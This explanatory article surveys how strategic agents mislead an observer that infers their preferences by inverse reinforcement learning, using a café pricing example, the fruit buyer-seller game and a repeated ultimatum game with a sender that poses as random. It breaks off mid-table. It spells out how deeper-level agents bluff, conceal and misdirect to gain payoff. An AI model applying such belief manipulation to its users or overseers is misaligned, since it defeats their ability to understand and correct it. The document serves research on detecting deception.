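# How a strategic agent can manipulate the model another agent uses to learn its preferences

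## How an observer infers preferences, and how the observed agent can anticipate it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the agent, and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Psychologists study the same inference in people as part of theory of mind, the ability to model another agent's beliefs, desires and plans.

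The observed agent has private preferences. The observer infers them from the agent's actions and acts on the result, for instance by setting a price. If the observer's next move matters to the observed agent, the agent has a reason to care what the observer infers, and it may choose actions that mislead the observer. An observer that expects this may reinterpret or ignore what it sees.

### From a choice to a belief

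*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. An observer would conclude that she values good coffee highly, since otherwise the walk would not be worth it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns this inference into a calculation.

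Take some invented numbers. The walk costs 3 units of effort. To an enthusiast, café coffee is worth 5 units more than machine coffee, so the trip nets +2. To an ordinary drinker it is worth only 1 more, so the trip nets −2. Suppose that one office worker in five is an enthusiast, that enthusiasts make the trip 88% of the time, and that ordinary drinkers make it 12% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's new belief:

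P(preference | action) ∝ P(action | preference) × P(preference)

The product is 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176 for the enthusiast and 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096 for the ordinary drinker. After seeing the walk, the observer therefore assigns a probability of about 65% to "enthusiast", up from 20%. If the colleague had stayed at the machine, that probability would have dropped to 3%.

The 88% and 12% come from the softmax choice rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

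P(a | r) = exp(β·Q(a, r)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′, r))

Here Q(a, r) is the total value that an agent with preferences r can expect from action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, so its choices carry no information, and as β grows it almost never errs. The café example uses β = 1. With β = 0.5 the same walk would raise the observer's belief to only about 40%, and with β = 3 to 99%.

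Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the general method on these two formulas. They wanted a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer, because many different rewards usually explain the same behaviour. They explicitly assumed that the observed agent tries to maximise its total reward and that it follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with what has happened before. The second assumption lets the observer treat each action as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities together.

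An agent can exploit this method because the values Q come from a decision problem with no observer in it, so the method treats the agent as if nobody were watching. Alon, Schulz and colleagues call this kind of inference naive. The softmax rule does not fix the problem, because it allows only for mistakes that are unrelated to the observer, while an agent that wants to mislead will deviate in the direction that moves the observer's belief.

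Recent work still relies on a version of this assumption. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy in each round, watches a follower respond, and picks the next policy to learn as much as possible about the follower's reward. They prove that the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that every response is a softmax best reply to the current round's policy, so it doesn't cover a follower who anticipates the policy the leader will settle on and responds with that in mind.

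### Planning through the inference

The observer is now the café's owner, who notes on Friday whether the colleague comes in and uses this to set her personal price for the five working days of the following week. If the owner thinks the colleague is more likely than not to be an enthusiast, the owner charges her an extra 1.5. Otherwise she pays the normal price.

An enthusiast who gives this no thought visits on Friday and gains 2. The owner's belief rises to 65%, the surcharge follows, and each of next week's five visits is worth only 0.5, so her total including Friday is 4.5. An enthusiast who knows how the owner reasons can do better by drinking machine coffee on Friday. She gives up the 2, but the owner's belief falls to 3%, the price stays normal, and she gains 10 next week.

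*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) expresses the chain from the observed agent's policy to its payoff as a product of derivatives. These measure how much the observed agent's policy changes the observer's belief, how much that belief changes the observer's policy, and how much the observer's policy changes its actual choice, which affects the observed agent's payoff. Because the factors are multiplied, the observed agent gains nothing from manipulating the belief if any of them is zero. For example, the enthusiast has no reason to stay away if the owner cannot tell customers apart or has fixed prices permanently.

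### Levels of modelling

The owner can anticipate this too, and the customer can then anticipate the owner's reasoning. Researchers give each step a level based on how many nested models the agent's reasoning contains. Alon, Schulz and colleagues start at −1, and in their simulations, as here, the two sides take alternate levels. The levels in the café example are as follows.

| Level | Who | Takes the other side to be | Result |
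|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Customer | Nobody in particular | An enthusiast visits on Friday 88% of the time |
| 0 | Owner | A level −1 customer | Ordinary IRL: an absence cuts the belief in "enthusiast" from 20% to 3% |
| 1 | Customer | A level 0 owner | An enthusiast stays away on Friday more than 99% of the time |
| 2 | Owner | A level 1 customer | IRL with the level 1 policy as the likelihood: an absence moves the belief only from 20% to 22% |
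| 3 | Customer | A level 2 owner | No surcharge follows either way, so an enthusiast visits 88% of the time again |

The level 2 owner knows that both kinds of customer tend to stay away, so an absence tells the owner almost nothing. A visit misleads the owner. Level 1 enthusiasts hardly ever come in on a Friday, so the owner assumes a visitor is an ordinary drinker who made a mistake, and assigns less than a 1% probability to the visitor being an enthusiast. The level 3 customer can therefore visit. Other prices would change the results at the higher levels, but in general, customers at odd levels plan by anticipating the owner's inference, and owners at even levels from 2 upward correct their inference for that planning.

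The table also shows how a wrong guess about depth can lead to a wrong inference about preferences. If a level 2 owner meets a level −1 enthusiast who simply wanted coffee, the owner interprets her honest visit as a slip and misjudges her preferences. This happens because of strict nesting, under which a level k agent considers only opponents of exactly level k−1. Alon, Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that strict nesting can make agents needlessly sceptical of naive partners.

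### The interactive POMDP

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) formalizes these levels with the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or IPOMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible states, updates it after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected value under that distribution. Other agents appear in a POMDP only as noise in the environment.

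In an IPOMDP, an agent is uncertain about the other agent as well as the physical situation, so each possible state pairs a physical situation with a model of the other agent. That model can include the other agent's preferences and beliefs. After the modelling agent acts and receives an observation, it reweights the candidate models by how well each predicted the other agent's action. It also works out what the other agent must have seen and how that changed the other agent's beliefs. This second update lets an agent plan belief manipulation, because the agent can predict what the observer will believe after each action the agent might take.

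Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no action changes another agent's model directly and that no agent can inspect another's model. An agent can therefore change another's belief only by changing something the other can see, and all the manipulation discussed here works this way.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives a friendlier example of the same nesting. Zoe wants to run into Ali, who picks a bar by softmax on its quality minus its distance from his workplace. She does not know where he works. If she finds him in one bar tonight, she can infer which workplaces are likely and choose tomorrow's bar accordingly. Her choice contains an inference about his choice, which a single Bayesian network cannot represent.

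If beliefs about beliefs are nested without limit, nobody can compute the best action exactly, so the workable version stops at a fixed depth. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) writes the states of a level l agent as S × M(l−1), which pairs physical situations with models of the other agent one level down. The bottom agent has only S. Both IPOMDP papers call this agent level 0, while Alon, Schulz and colleagues start at −1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also let an agent consider models from all the lower levels at once, not just the level directly below. An owner built that way could learn from experience whether a customer was naive or scheming.

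Computation grows exponentially with depth. With M candidate models at each level, solving a level l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

### Why an agent cannot see above its own level

A level k agent considers only opponents up to level k−1. It gives any other hypothesis a prior probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no evidence can raise that probability. The level 0 owner who faces a level 1 enthusiast therefore interprets her behaviour as that of the naive customer who fits it best, and confidently arrives at the wrong estimate of 3%.

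Adding the missing hypothesis only moves the problem to a higher level. An owner who can imagine level 1 customers is a level 2 owner, who cannot imagine level 3 customers. Removing the limit on levels leads to self-reference. The owner would need a model of a customer who models the owner exactly, and that model would have to contain a full copy of the owner, including the model itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

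Alon, Barnby and colleagues conclude that this limit leaves shallow agents open to manipulation by deeper ones in games where the deeper agent gains from the shallow agent's false beliefs. This conclusion applies only to agents that rely solely on their opponent models. They also point out that an agent may still notice that behaviour doesn't match its expectations, even when it has no hypothesis to explain the mismatch.

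### Concealment and misdirection

An agent that wants to keep its preferences private can try to keep an observer from learning anything about them or make it believe something false. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardiña (2017) call these dissimulation ("hiding the real") and simulation ("showing the false"), and apply them to an agent moving towards a secret destination. For example, a van dissimulates by keeping to a road that leads equally well to two depots, and simulates by setting off towards the wrong depot and turning late.

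Under Bayes' rule, concealment means acting in a way that is about equally probable under every preference, so that the observer's belief barely changes. The clearest case is pooling, in which agents with different private preferences, or types, all choose the same action. Misdirection means choosing actions that the observer considers more probable under a false preference than under the true one. It tends to sacrifice more reward at first than concealment does. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) notes that fabricating a false goal often means giving up genuine reward in the short term for a stronger and more persistent effect.

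Whether an action misdirects the observer or only conceals the agent's preference depends on the observer's level. When the enthusiast drinks machine coffee on Friday, she misdirects a level 0 owner, whose belief drops to 3%, but only conceals her taste from a level 2 owner, whose belief barely moves.

### When manipulation pays

Alon, Barnby and colleagues say deception requires motivation and capacity. The observed agent has a motivation to deceive if it gains when the observer acts on a false belief, so the two agents' interests must diverge somewhere. In the setting they study, the observed agent has the capacity to deceive if its model of the observer is good enough to predict what belief each action will produce.

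An agent can also learn to manipulate an observer without representing anyone's beliefs, by finding out through trial and error which of its actions get favourable responses. Alon, Schulz and colleagues mention game-playing systems that learned ruses this way. This takes enough practice against an observer that does not change much in the meantime, whereas an agent with an explicit model of the observer can work out a ruse before their first encounter.

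When the two agents' interests align, the same planning becomes teaching. If the café's owner wanted to know whose favourite beans to stock, the enthusiast would benefit from visiting more conspicuously than she otherwise might. Robotics researchers call a robot's behaviour legible when the robot picks movements that make its goal easy to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work in which an agent can make its goal ever clearer, but its plan gets worse as it does so. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) derives both goal obfuscation and goal legibility from a single framework with one acting agent and one observer. So we cannot tell whether an agent will inform or mislead an observer just from knowing that it can model one.

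### What is built in and what emerges

Many systems mislead observers because people designed them to. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to hide its destination in a grid world from an observer that learns from each completed trip. They reward the agent for lowering the probability that the observer assigns to the true destination, and note that such rewards typically have to be designed by hand. Their results are evidence about how well an agent can deceive a learning observer, but not about whether it would try to without that reward.

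Alon, Schulz and colleagues contrast their simulations with those of Strouse and colleagues, whose agents earned extra reward for making their actions less informative about their intentions when competing, and more informative when cooperating. The buyers in Alon, Schulz and colleagues' own buyer and seller game receive no such bonus, but they still behave misleadingly when maximising their ordinary payoffs.

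Manipulation of that sort is unprompted in the sense that the agent received no instruction, demonstration or special reward term for it. The researchers may still have built in some of what made it possible. Alon, Schulz and colleagues, for example, gave each deceptive buyer a working copy of the seller's inference and pricing rule, and a payoff at odds with the seller's. The buyers worked out for themselves that misleading the seller raised their payoff, and how to do it. In other kinds of evidence, a theorem may assume a far-sighted manipulator, and a language model may have been trained on many accounts of haggling before anyone asks it to bargain. We therefore need to distinguish what the researchers built in from what emerged in each case.

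## Simulated planners: a buyer who misleads a seller about its tastes

Alon, Schulz and colleagues made their buyer and seller game small enough to work out every agent's behaviour. A buyer takes a piece of fruit while a seller watches, the seller sets prices, and the buyer then makes a purchase. The researchers wanted to know whether bluffing and scepticism would appear without any reward for either, and how each added level of modelling would change them.

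### Three stages

In the first stage, the buyer starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. It walks to one fruit and eats it, earning the fruit's reward r minus the distance d to it. The seller sees which fruit the buyer picks and knows both distances, but not the rewards. In the second stage, the seller sets a price m for each fruit. In the third, the buyer must buy one of the fruits and earns r − m, while the seller earns m.

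The two rewards always add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. A single number therefore describes the buyer's taste, and the seller initially considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. Because the prices have a fixed sum, the seller cannot raise the price of the orange without lowering the price of the apple.

Let x be the buyer's reward from the orange and m the orange's price. In the third stage, buying the orange gains the buyer x − m, and buying the apple gains it (10 − x) − (10 − m), or m − x. The buyer chooses the fruit with the positive gain and earns |x − m|. A seller who knew x could set m close to it and leave the buyer almost nothing, so the buyer has an interest in the seller getting x wrong.

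Only the first choice of fruit can influence the prices. The buyers at levels −1, 1 and 3 have identical payoffs and differ only in how they model the seller when they make that choice. A level −1 buyer treats its two choices as unrelated and makes each by the softmax rule. A level 0 seller inverts that rule with ordinary Bayesian IRL and sets the prices that maximise its expected revenue. A level 1 buyer adds the effect on prices to the value of picking fruit a:

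Q₁(a) = r(a) − d(a) + E[r(i) − m₀(i, a)]

Here i is the fruit that the buyer will purchase in the third stage, and m₀(i, a) is the price a level 0 seller would charge for it after seeing a. The buyer finds that price by running the seller's whole calculation once for each fruit it might pick. The level 2 seller and the level 3 buyer repeat this inference and planning one level up.

### The bluff in exact numbers

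The numbers below come from a simplified version of the game, worked out for this reference and not taken from the paper. Its buyers never make mistakes, and its seller maximises expected revenue from whichever fruit the buyer buys, whereas the paper's pricing formula counts only revenue from the fruit being priced. The apple is 2 steps away and the orange is 8. Our buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1.

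A level −1 buyer compares 9 − 8 = 1 for the orange with 1 − 2 = −1 for the apple, and takes the orange. In general, these buyers take the orange if x − 8 > (10 − x) − 2, which simplifies to x > 8. With tastes spread evenly from 0 to 10, 20% take the orange and 80% take the apple.

The level 0 seller knows this rule, so after an orange choice it concludes that x lies between 8 and 10. Every buyer in that range will pay 8 for the orange. At a higher price m, some of them switch to the apple, which then costs less than 2. Expected revenue is then (10 − m)(m − 4), which falls as m rises above 8. The seller therefore charges 8, and our buyer's total is 1 + 1 = 2.

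After an apple choice the seller concludes that x lies between 0 and 8. At an orange price of m, a share (8 − m)/8 of these buyers purchase the orange at m, and a share m/8 purchase the apple at 10 − m. Expected revenue is

m(8 − m)/8 + (10 − m)m/8 = m(9 − m)/4

which peaks at m = 4.50.

The level 1 buyer can therefore take the unwanted apple, lose 1, and then buy the orange at 4.50 for a gain of 4.5, which totals 3.5, compared with 2 for honesty. For any x above 8, taking the orange earns 2(x − 8) in total, while taking the apple earns (8 − x) + (x − 4.5) = 3.5 whatever the exact taste. Honesty is better only if 2(x − 8) is more than 3.5, so only buyers with x above 9.75 still take the orange, and the other 97.5% take the apple.

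A level 2 seller has worked this out. If the buyer chooses the orange, the seller now infers that x is between 9.75 and 10 and charges 9.75. If the buyer chooses the apple, x could be anywhere from 0 to 9.75, and the expected revenue is m(19.75 − 2m)/9.75, which is highest when m is about 4.94.

Bluffing is now less profitable for the level 3 buyer, but it still beats honesty. If our buyer bluffs by taking the apple, it gains −1 + (9 − 4.94) = 3.06. If it honestly takes the orange, it gains 1 and then chooses between an orange at 9.75 and an apple at 0.25. The apple is the better buy and adds 0.75, for a total of 1.75. Even a buyer who values the orange at the full 10 gets only 2.25 from honesty, compared with 3.06 from bluffing, so all level 3 buyers take the apple.

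| Buyer's level | Takes the orange if x is above | Share taking the apple | Information in the choice | Orange price set by the seller one level up, after an apple | Same, after an orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 80% | 0.72 bits | 4.50 | 8 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 97.5% | 0.17 bits | 4.94 | 9.75 |
| 3 | Never | 100% | 0 bits | 5.00 | Undefined |

The level 4 seller in the last row prices the orange at 5 after the buyer chooses the apple, the same price it would set without seeing a choice. Its price after an orange choice is undefined, because the seller gives that choice probability zero and Bayes' rule does not define an update on such events.

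Scepticism does little for the seller's income, because it prevents false conclusions but cannot recover information that the buyers have stopped providing. The level 0 seller earns 5.65 on average against naive buyers and 5.04 against level 1 buyers. A level 2 seller earns only slightly more against level 1 buyers, at 5.12. Against level 3 buyers it earns 5.00, which it could have earned without observing any buyers by charging 5 for each fruit.

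### Measuring the deception

Alon, Schulz and colleagues use three quantities from information theory to describe the agents' behaviour. These are only for analysing the results, and no agent maximises any of them.

The mutual information between the buyer's taste and its first choice measures how much seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about the taste, on average. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the error-free example, taste fully determines the choice, so the mutual information equals the unpredictability of the choice, −Σ p log₂ p. An 80/20 split between choices gives 0.72 bits, and a 97.5/2.5 split gives 0.17. A low value means the buyer is concealing its taste. Mutual information does not measure misdirection, because a buyer who always picked the fruit it liked less could be as informative as an honest one to anybody who knew the habit.

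The researchers measure how much the buyer's choice changes the seller's belief using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the seller ignores what it saw, the divergence is zero. In the example, an apple choice moves the level 0 seller by 0.32 bits and the level 2 seller by only 0.04, while an orange choice moves them by 2.32 and 5.32 bits respectively. The level 2 seller therefore infers less than the naive level 0 seller from the choice that bluffers make, and more from the choice that they avoid.

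The divergence can be positive even when a choice only confirms the seller's first guess, because the seller's belief becomes narrower. Alon, Schulz and colleagues point this out in a note on their assumption of flat priors. A seller who knows that a signal carries no information would change neither its average estimate nor its uncertainty.

Their last measure is the KL divergence between the policy the seller attributes to the buyer and the one the buyer follows. A large value indicates misdirection, meaning that the seller is interpreting the choice with the wrong model. The softmax rule keeps this measure finite. In the error-free example it would be infinite for every buyer who does something the seller thinks impossible, so counting wrong predictions is easier there. The level 0 seller is wrong about 17.5% of level 1 buyers, those with x between 8 and 9.75. The level 2 seller is wrong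 about 2.5% of level 3 buyers.

### Where the simulated buyer bluffs

The buyers in the actual simulation choose less decisively, because Alon, Schulz and colleagues used a softmax rule with β = 0.5. The researchers also varied the distances to the fruits, which shows when bluffing is worthwhile. The naive buyer reveals most when the two fruits are about equally far away, because its choice then depends on taste. The level 0 seller treats every choice as evidence of taste, whatever the layout. If a buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, this seller prices apples just below 8.

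The level 1 buyer bluffs most when one fruit is very close. When the apple is no more than about 2 steps away, the buyer takes it almost regardless of taste. A buyer who loves oranges loses little by skipping the orange, because the walk would use up most of the orange's reward, and it avoids revealing its preference to the seller.

The level 1 buyer bluffs more subtly when the apple is farther away than the orange. If the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer starts to favour it when its value exceeds 7, while the level 1 buyer waits until about 7.5. A level 1 buyer whose value for the apple falls between these thresholds picks an orange although it would rather have the apple. The level 0 seller then underestimates the buyer's taste for apples and offers them at a low price.

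When the fruits are equally far away, it is hard to infer a level 1 buyer's taste from its choice. A naive buyer who values the apple at 6 clearly favours it, but a level 1 buyer with the same taste is about evenly split. This is because both choices lead to the same total gain in the error-free version of the game. With both distances at 5, a buyer who values the apple at 6 can pick it first and gain 1. It then faces an apple price of 6.25 and an orange price of 3.75, and gains another 0.25 by buying the orange. If it picks the orange first, it loses 1 but can then buy the apple at 3.75 for a gain of 2.25. Both plans total 1.25. The same tie holds for every apple value between 3.75 and 6.25, so these buyers have no reason to pick one fruit first rather than the other.

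The level 2 seller's prices follow from this pattern. When the apple is 1 step away, every buyer takes it, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and prices the two fruits equally. When the apple is further away, bluffing takes more steps, so choosing the apple is somewhat more credible evidence that the buyer likes apples. The seller raises the apple's price, but by less than it would for a naive buyer. Once the apple is further away than the orange, the seller treats choosing it as very strong evidence of a strong taste for apples, because a level 1 buyer with a moderate taste for them would have taken the orange.

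That last inference is right for level 1 buyers but badly wrong for naive ones. In the worked example, suppose a naive buyer who values the orange at 8.5 goes and gets it. A level 0 seller would charge 8 and make the sale. The level 2 seller charges 9.75, so the buyer switches to the apple and the seller collects 0.25. Losses from excessive suspicion matter more when the two sides keep meeting, as in the next section's games.

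The level 3 buyer mostly makes the same choices as the level 1 buyer, even though the seller now recognizes the deception. It has to, because an honest choice would identify it as an enthusiast and lead the seller to set a very high price.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues still find a small deception when the fruits are at fairly similar distances. As the apple's distance goes from 3 to 3.5, the level 1 buyer's choices become more informative and the level 3 buyer's become less so. Between 4 and 5 the pattern reverses. They interpret this as the level 3 buyer hiding its taste where the level 2 seller is paying attention, and suspect the effect would be stronger in a less constrained game. The interpretation is plausible, but it rests on slight differences over a narrow range of distances. Overall, the level 3 buyer cannot misrepresent its preferences much more than the level 1 buyer already does.

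### Does more depth keep paying?

Alon, Schulz and colleagues suggest from this sequence that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like theirs. The level 1 buyer's bluff makes the level 2 seller broadly sceptical, which leaves the level 3 buyer little room to manipulate it. They add that the result depends heavily on how cautiously the level 2 seller sets its prices. It may also depend on the buyer having only two actions, because once every type of buyer takes the apple, the choice carries no information and a buyer who reasons more deeply cannot hide anything further.

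In earlier simulations, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tested depth with more actions. The simulations were tournaments in four zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss: rock–paper–scissors, two variants with five actions each, and a bidding game in which both players spend tokens worth 1 to 5 over five rounds. The agents predict moves rather than infer hidden preferences. The paper's depth numbers also run about one higher than those used here, so its first-order theory of mind is roughly level 0 and its fourth order is roughly level 3. The match is only rough because even the paper's simplest agent learns from its opponent's past moves.

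These agents also keep a separate prediction for every depth up to their own, rather than nesting strictly, and trust each prediction according to how accurate it has been recently.

In rock–paper–scissors, level 0 agents beat level −1 opponents as long as they learned at more than a minimal rate, and level 1 agents beat level 0 opponents by a slightly smaller margin. Level 2 agents had only a small edge over level 1. Level 3 agents had no edge over level 2, and whichever of the two learned faster tended to win. Results were similar in the bidding game, where the average score of level 2 agents against level 1 opponents, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose above 0.1 only when the opponent did not learn.

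De Weerd and colleagues had suspected that three actions were too few for deep reasoning, since an agent can make only three different predictions. Giving the agents five actions helped level 2 agents against opponents that never learned, but each additional level of reasoning still brought a smaller benefit, so the small number of actions doesn't fully explain the levelling off.

The proposed explanation is that the shallower agent changes how it plays when its predictions fail. A level 1 agent at first predicts a level 2 agent successfully, and both gradually play at greater depth. Once the level 2 agent plays in a way that the level 1 agent cannot model, all of the level 1 agent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence and drops back to the simplest play. The level 2 agent adjusts to exploit this, but its adjusted play is simple enough for the level 1 agent to recognise, and the level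 1 agent regains confidence. This constant switching makes the level 1 agent hard to predict, although it never works out what its opponent is doing.

The sceptical seller can also fall back on ignoring the buyer's choice and charging 5 for each fruit. In the zero-sum games, a player can similarly guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random. Such safe options limit what a deeper opponent can gain, provided the shallower agent knows when to use them.

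Deeper modelling of other agents can matter more when past experience is less useful. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) had two agents compete to trade coloured chips, which players needed to cross a board towards their goals, with a third agent who accepted the better offer. When the board and goals stayed the same for a thousand rounds, an agent with no model of others gained 14.8 points per negotiation against another such agent, and a level 0 agent gained 16.8 against the same rival. When every round brought a new board and new goals, the level 0 agent gained 22.0 and its rival gained nothing. The rival had no chance to learn which offers worked, so it asked for all the chips.

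Modelling others more deeply helped agents in these negotiations up to level 2, one level further than in the zero-sum games, but level 3 brought no significant improvement. Much of the benefit went to the third player, because modelling each other led the competitors to bid more generously. With the board fixed, two level 1 competitors gained 14.4 points each, compared with 15.0 for two agents without any model of others, while the third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1.

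Those negotiators could see each other's goals. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) is closer to the buyer and seller game because it studied two agents who alternated offers without knowing each other's goals. Each offer reveals something about the goal of the agent making it, because an agent would not propose a trade that left it worse off. A level 0 agent can use offers to infer its partner's goal, but gained no direct advantage from this. It made the concessions needed for a deal, and a partner with no model of others got the larger share.

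A level 1 agent can also choose offers to influence what its partner learns about its goal. In one example, one offer rules out five of the agent's possible goals and another rules out only two. The agent can make its goal plain or overstate the value of the chips it already holds to get a better deal, depending on which it expects to earn a higher score. Level 1 agents typically outscored level 0 partners, even when they misjudged how fast those partners learned. Some of that advantage may have come from honest signalling, because the agents' interests partly overlapped. Against partners with no theory of mind, level 1 agents did no better than level 0 agents, since those partners did not use offers to infer goals.

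In some other simulations, deeper reasoning keeps helping. De Weerd and colleagues describe a simulated hide-and-seek game by Devaine and colleagues in which only the agents that reasoned most deeply survived. They also cite Franke and Galeazzi's work on randomly generated games, where each additional level of reasoning still beat the one below, although simple agents could sometimes invade a population of only deep reasoners. The benefit of deeper reasoning therefore commonly levels off in these simulations, but not always. In the buyer and seller game, it levels off because the seller can ignore the buyer's behaviour.

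### The cost of nesting

Computation grows exponentially with depth even in the buyer and seller game. Suppose the buyer's taste can take 100 possible values and we compute everything from scratch. A level 3 buyer compares two fruits, and for each it simulates a level 2 seller, who works out what 100 different level 1 buyers would do. Each of those buyers compares two fruits and simulates a level 0 seller, who considers 100 naive buyers. The total is 2 × 100 × 2 × 100, or 40,000 naive decisions. A level 5 buyer would need 8 million.

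In such a small game, the agent can avoid most of this work by storing results. The level 0 seller's prices depend only on which fruit it saw, so two stored answers serve all 100 level 1 buyers. In a longer interaction, the other side's beliefs depend on everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows with every move. Alon, Schulz and colleagues report that the general problem is PSPACE-hard even when the interaction has a fixed end, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They conclude that agents cannot in practice compute the best policy at high levels both accurately and on time, and note that earlier theoretical work had gone no deeper than level 2.

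*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its deceptive agents to roughly level 1, citing earlier evidence that deeper recursion brings little benefit. That limit makes sense for an engineer who needs to save computation, but it is less reassuring for an observer, because the most damaging step in the buyer and seller game, from level −1 to level 1, also takes the least computation.

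*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) models a similar trade-off in evolution. Individuals give up some fitness for higher cognitive levels, which let them deceive lower-level opponents about their preferences in some encounters. In the other encounters, both sides see each other's preferences. Under some further assumptions, an outcome that is efficient for the population is stable only if an individual would gain less fitness by deviating from it than it effectively gives up to deceive.

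### What the researchers supplied

Every buyer in the buyer and seller game has the same payoff, but the level 1 buyer bluffs and the level −1 buyer does not. The difference must come from the level 1 buyer's model of the seller. In this game, a buyer that maximises reward and models the seller well enough will therefore manipulate the seller.

The simulation varies only the agents' depth and keeps their conflict of interests fixed. Alon, Schulz and colleagues argue that deception also requires such a conflict, but they don't test this by comparing simulations in which the conflict differs.

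The survey *AI Deception* distinguishes systems that designers train to deceive from systems that deceive because they have learned the wrong goal. The buyer fits neither description. Its designers did not tell it to deceive, but it pursues exactly the payoff they gave it, and in this game misleading the seller increases that payoff.

The researchers programmed theory of mind into the agents, and each buyer assumes it knows which kind of seller it faces. The simulation therefore does not test whether an agent would learn such a model, or how well a bluff would work if the model were slightly wrong. The seller always sees the buyer's choice and cannot rearrange the maze to make bluffing less worthwhile. Alon, Schulz and colleagues suggest both restrictions as topics for later work.

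The game also ends after one purchase, which makes the bluff harder to detect. In the worked example, a level 0 seller who served many customers would expect 80% of them to take the apple but would see 97.5% do so. It could notice that something was wrong even if it couldn't explain the buyers' behaviour. If the game were repeated, a buyer would have to keep its behaviour believable over many observations. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* studies a repeated exchange in which a level 1 agent misleads its partner by behaving as if it were choosing at random.

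## Simulated planners: posing as a random player in repeated bargaining

The fruit buyer had to mislead the seller only once. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated a deceiver that has to keep up its act for 12 rounds of bargaining. They then gave its victim a defence that requires no deeper reasoning about the deceiver. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph.)

### The repeated ultimatum game

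In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers part of it, in a multiple of 0.1, to a receiver. If the receiver accepts an offer a, it gets a and the sender keeps 1 − a. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver is the observer. It does not know the sender's type and has to infer it from the offers.

Level −1 senders come in three types. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the receiver's answers. The other two are threshold senders, which want to keep at least a share ψ for themselves and value an accepted offer a at 1 − a − ψ. The low-threshold sender (ψ = 0.1) gains from any accepted offer below 0.9, while the high-threshold sender (ψ = 0.5) gains only from those below 0.5.

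Both threshold senders treat an accepted offer as the ceiling for later offers and a rejected offer as the floor. Within those limits, they choose offers by applying the softmax rule to the immediate payoff, so they usually make the lowest offer still available.

The level 0 receiver runs ordinary IRL on the offers and plans ahead to the last round. Suppose it is confident that it faces a threshold sender, and the sender offers 0.1. Accepting would earn 0.1 now but cap every later offer at 0.1, while rejecting gives up 0.1 and pushes later offers higher. The receiver therefore keeps rejecting until the sender reaches its limit, or until too few rounds remain for higher offers to make up for another rejection. In the similar simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, offers climbed for about six rounds before the senders' thresholds stopped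 them.

A random sender's next offer does not depend on whether the receiver accepts the current one, so the receiver gains nothing by rejecting an offer and does best by accepting every one. A sender who wants to keep most of the money would therefore like the receiver to think its offers are random.

### Opening high, then cutting

A level 1 sender has the same payoff as a threshold sender but also models the level 0 receiver. It searches possible sequences of offers and simulates the receiver's belief and answer at each step. It finds a plan that starts with a fairly high offer and then drops sharply.

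The high opening works because threshold senders almost never make one. With softmax temperature T, which is 1/β, a threshold sender opens with offer a with probability

P(a) = exp(−a/T) / Σ exp(−a′/T)

The threshold ψ drops out because it lowers the value of every offer equally, so both threshold senders open in the same way. Alon and colleagues give the receiver a temperature of 0.1. If threshold senders have the same temperature, they open with 0 about 63% of the time and with 0.5 only about 0.4% of the time. A random sender opens with 0.5 one time in 11, or 9.1%. If the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, its belief in "random" after an opening of 0.5 is

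0.0909 / (0.0909 + 2 × 0.0043) ≈ 0.91

A single offer has moved the receiver from 33% to 91%. The same calculation for other openings and temperatures gives the following beliefs.

| Opening offer | T = 0.01 | T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 7% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 16% | 26% |
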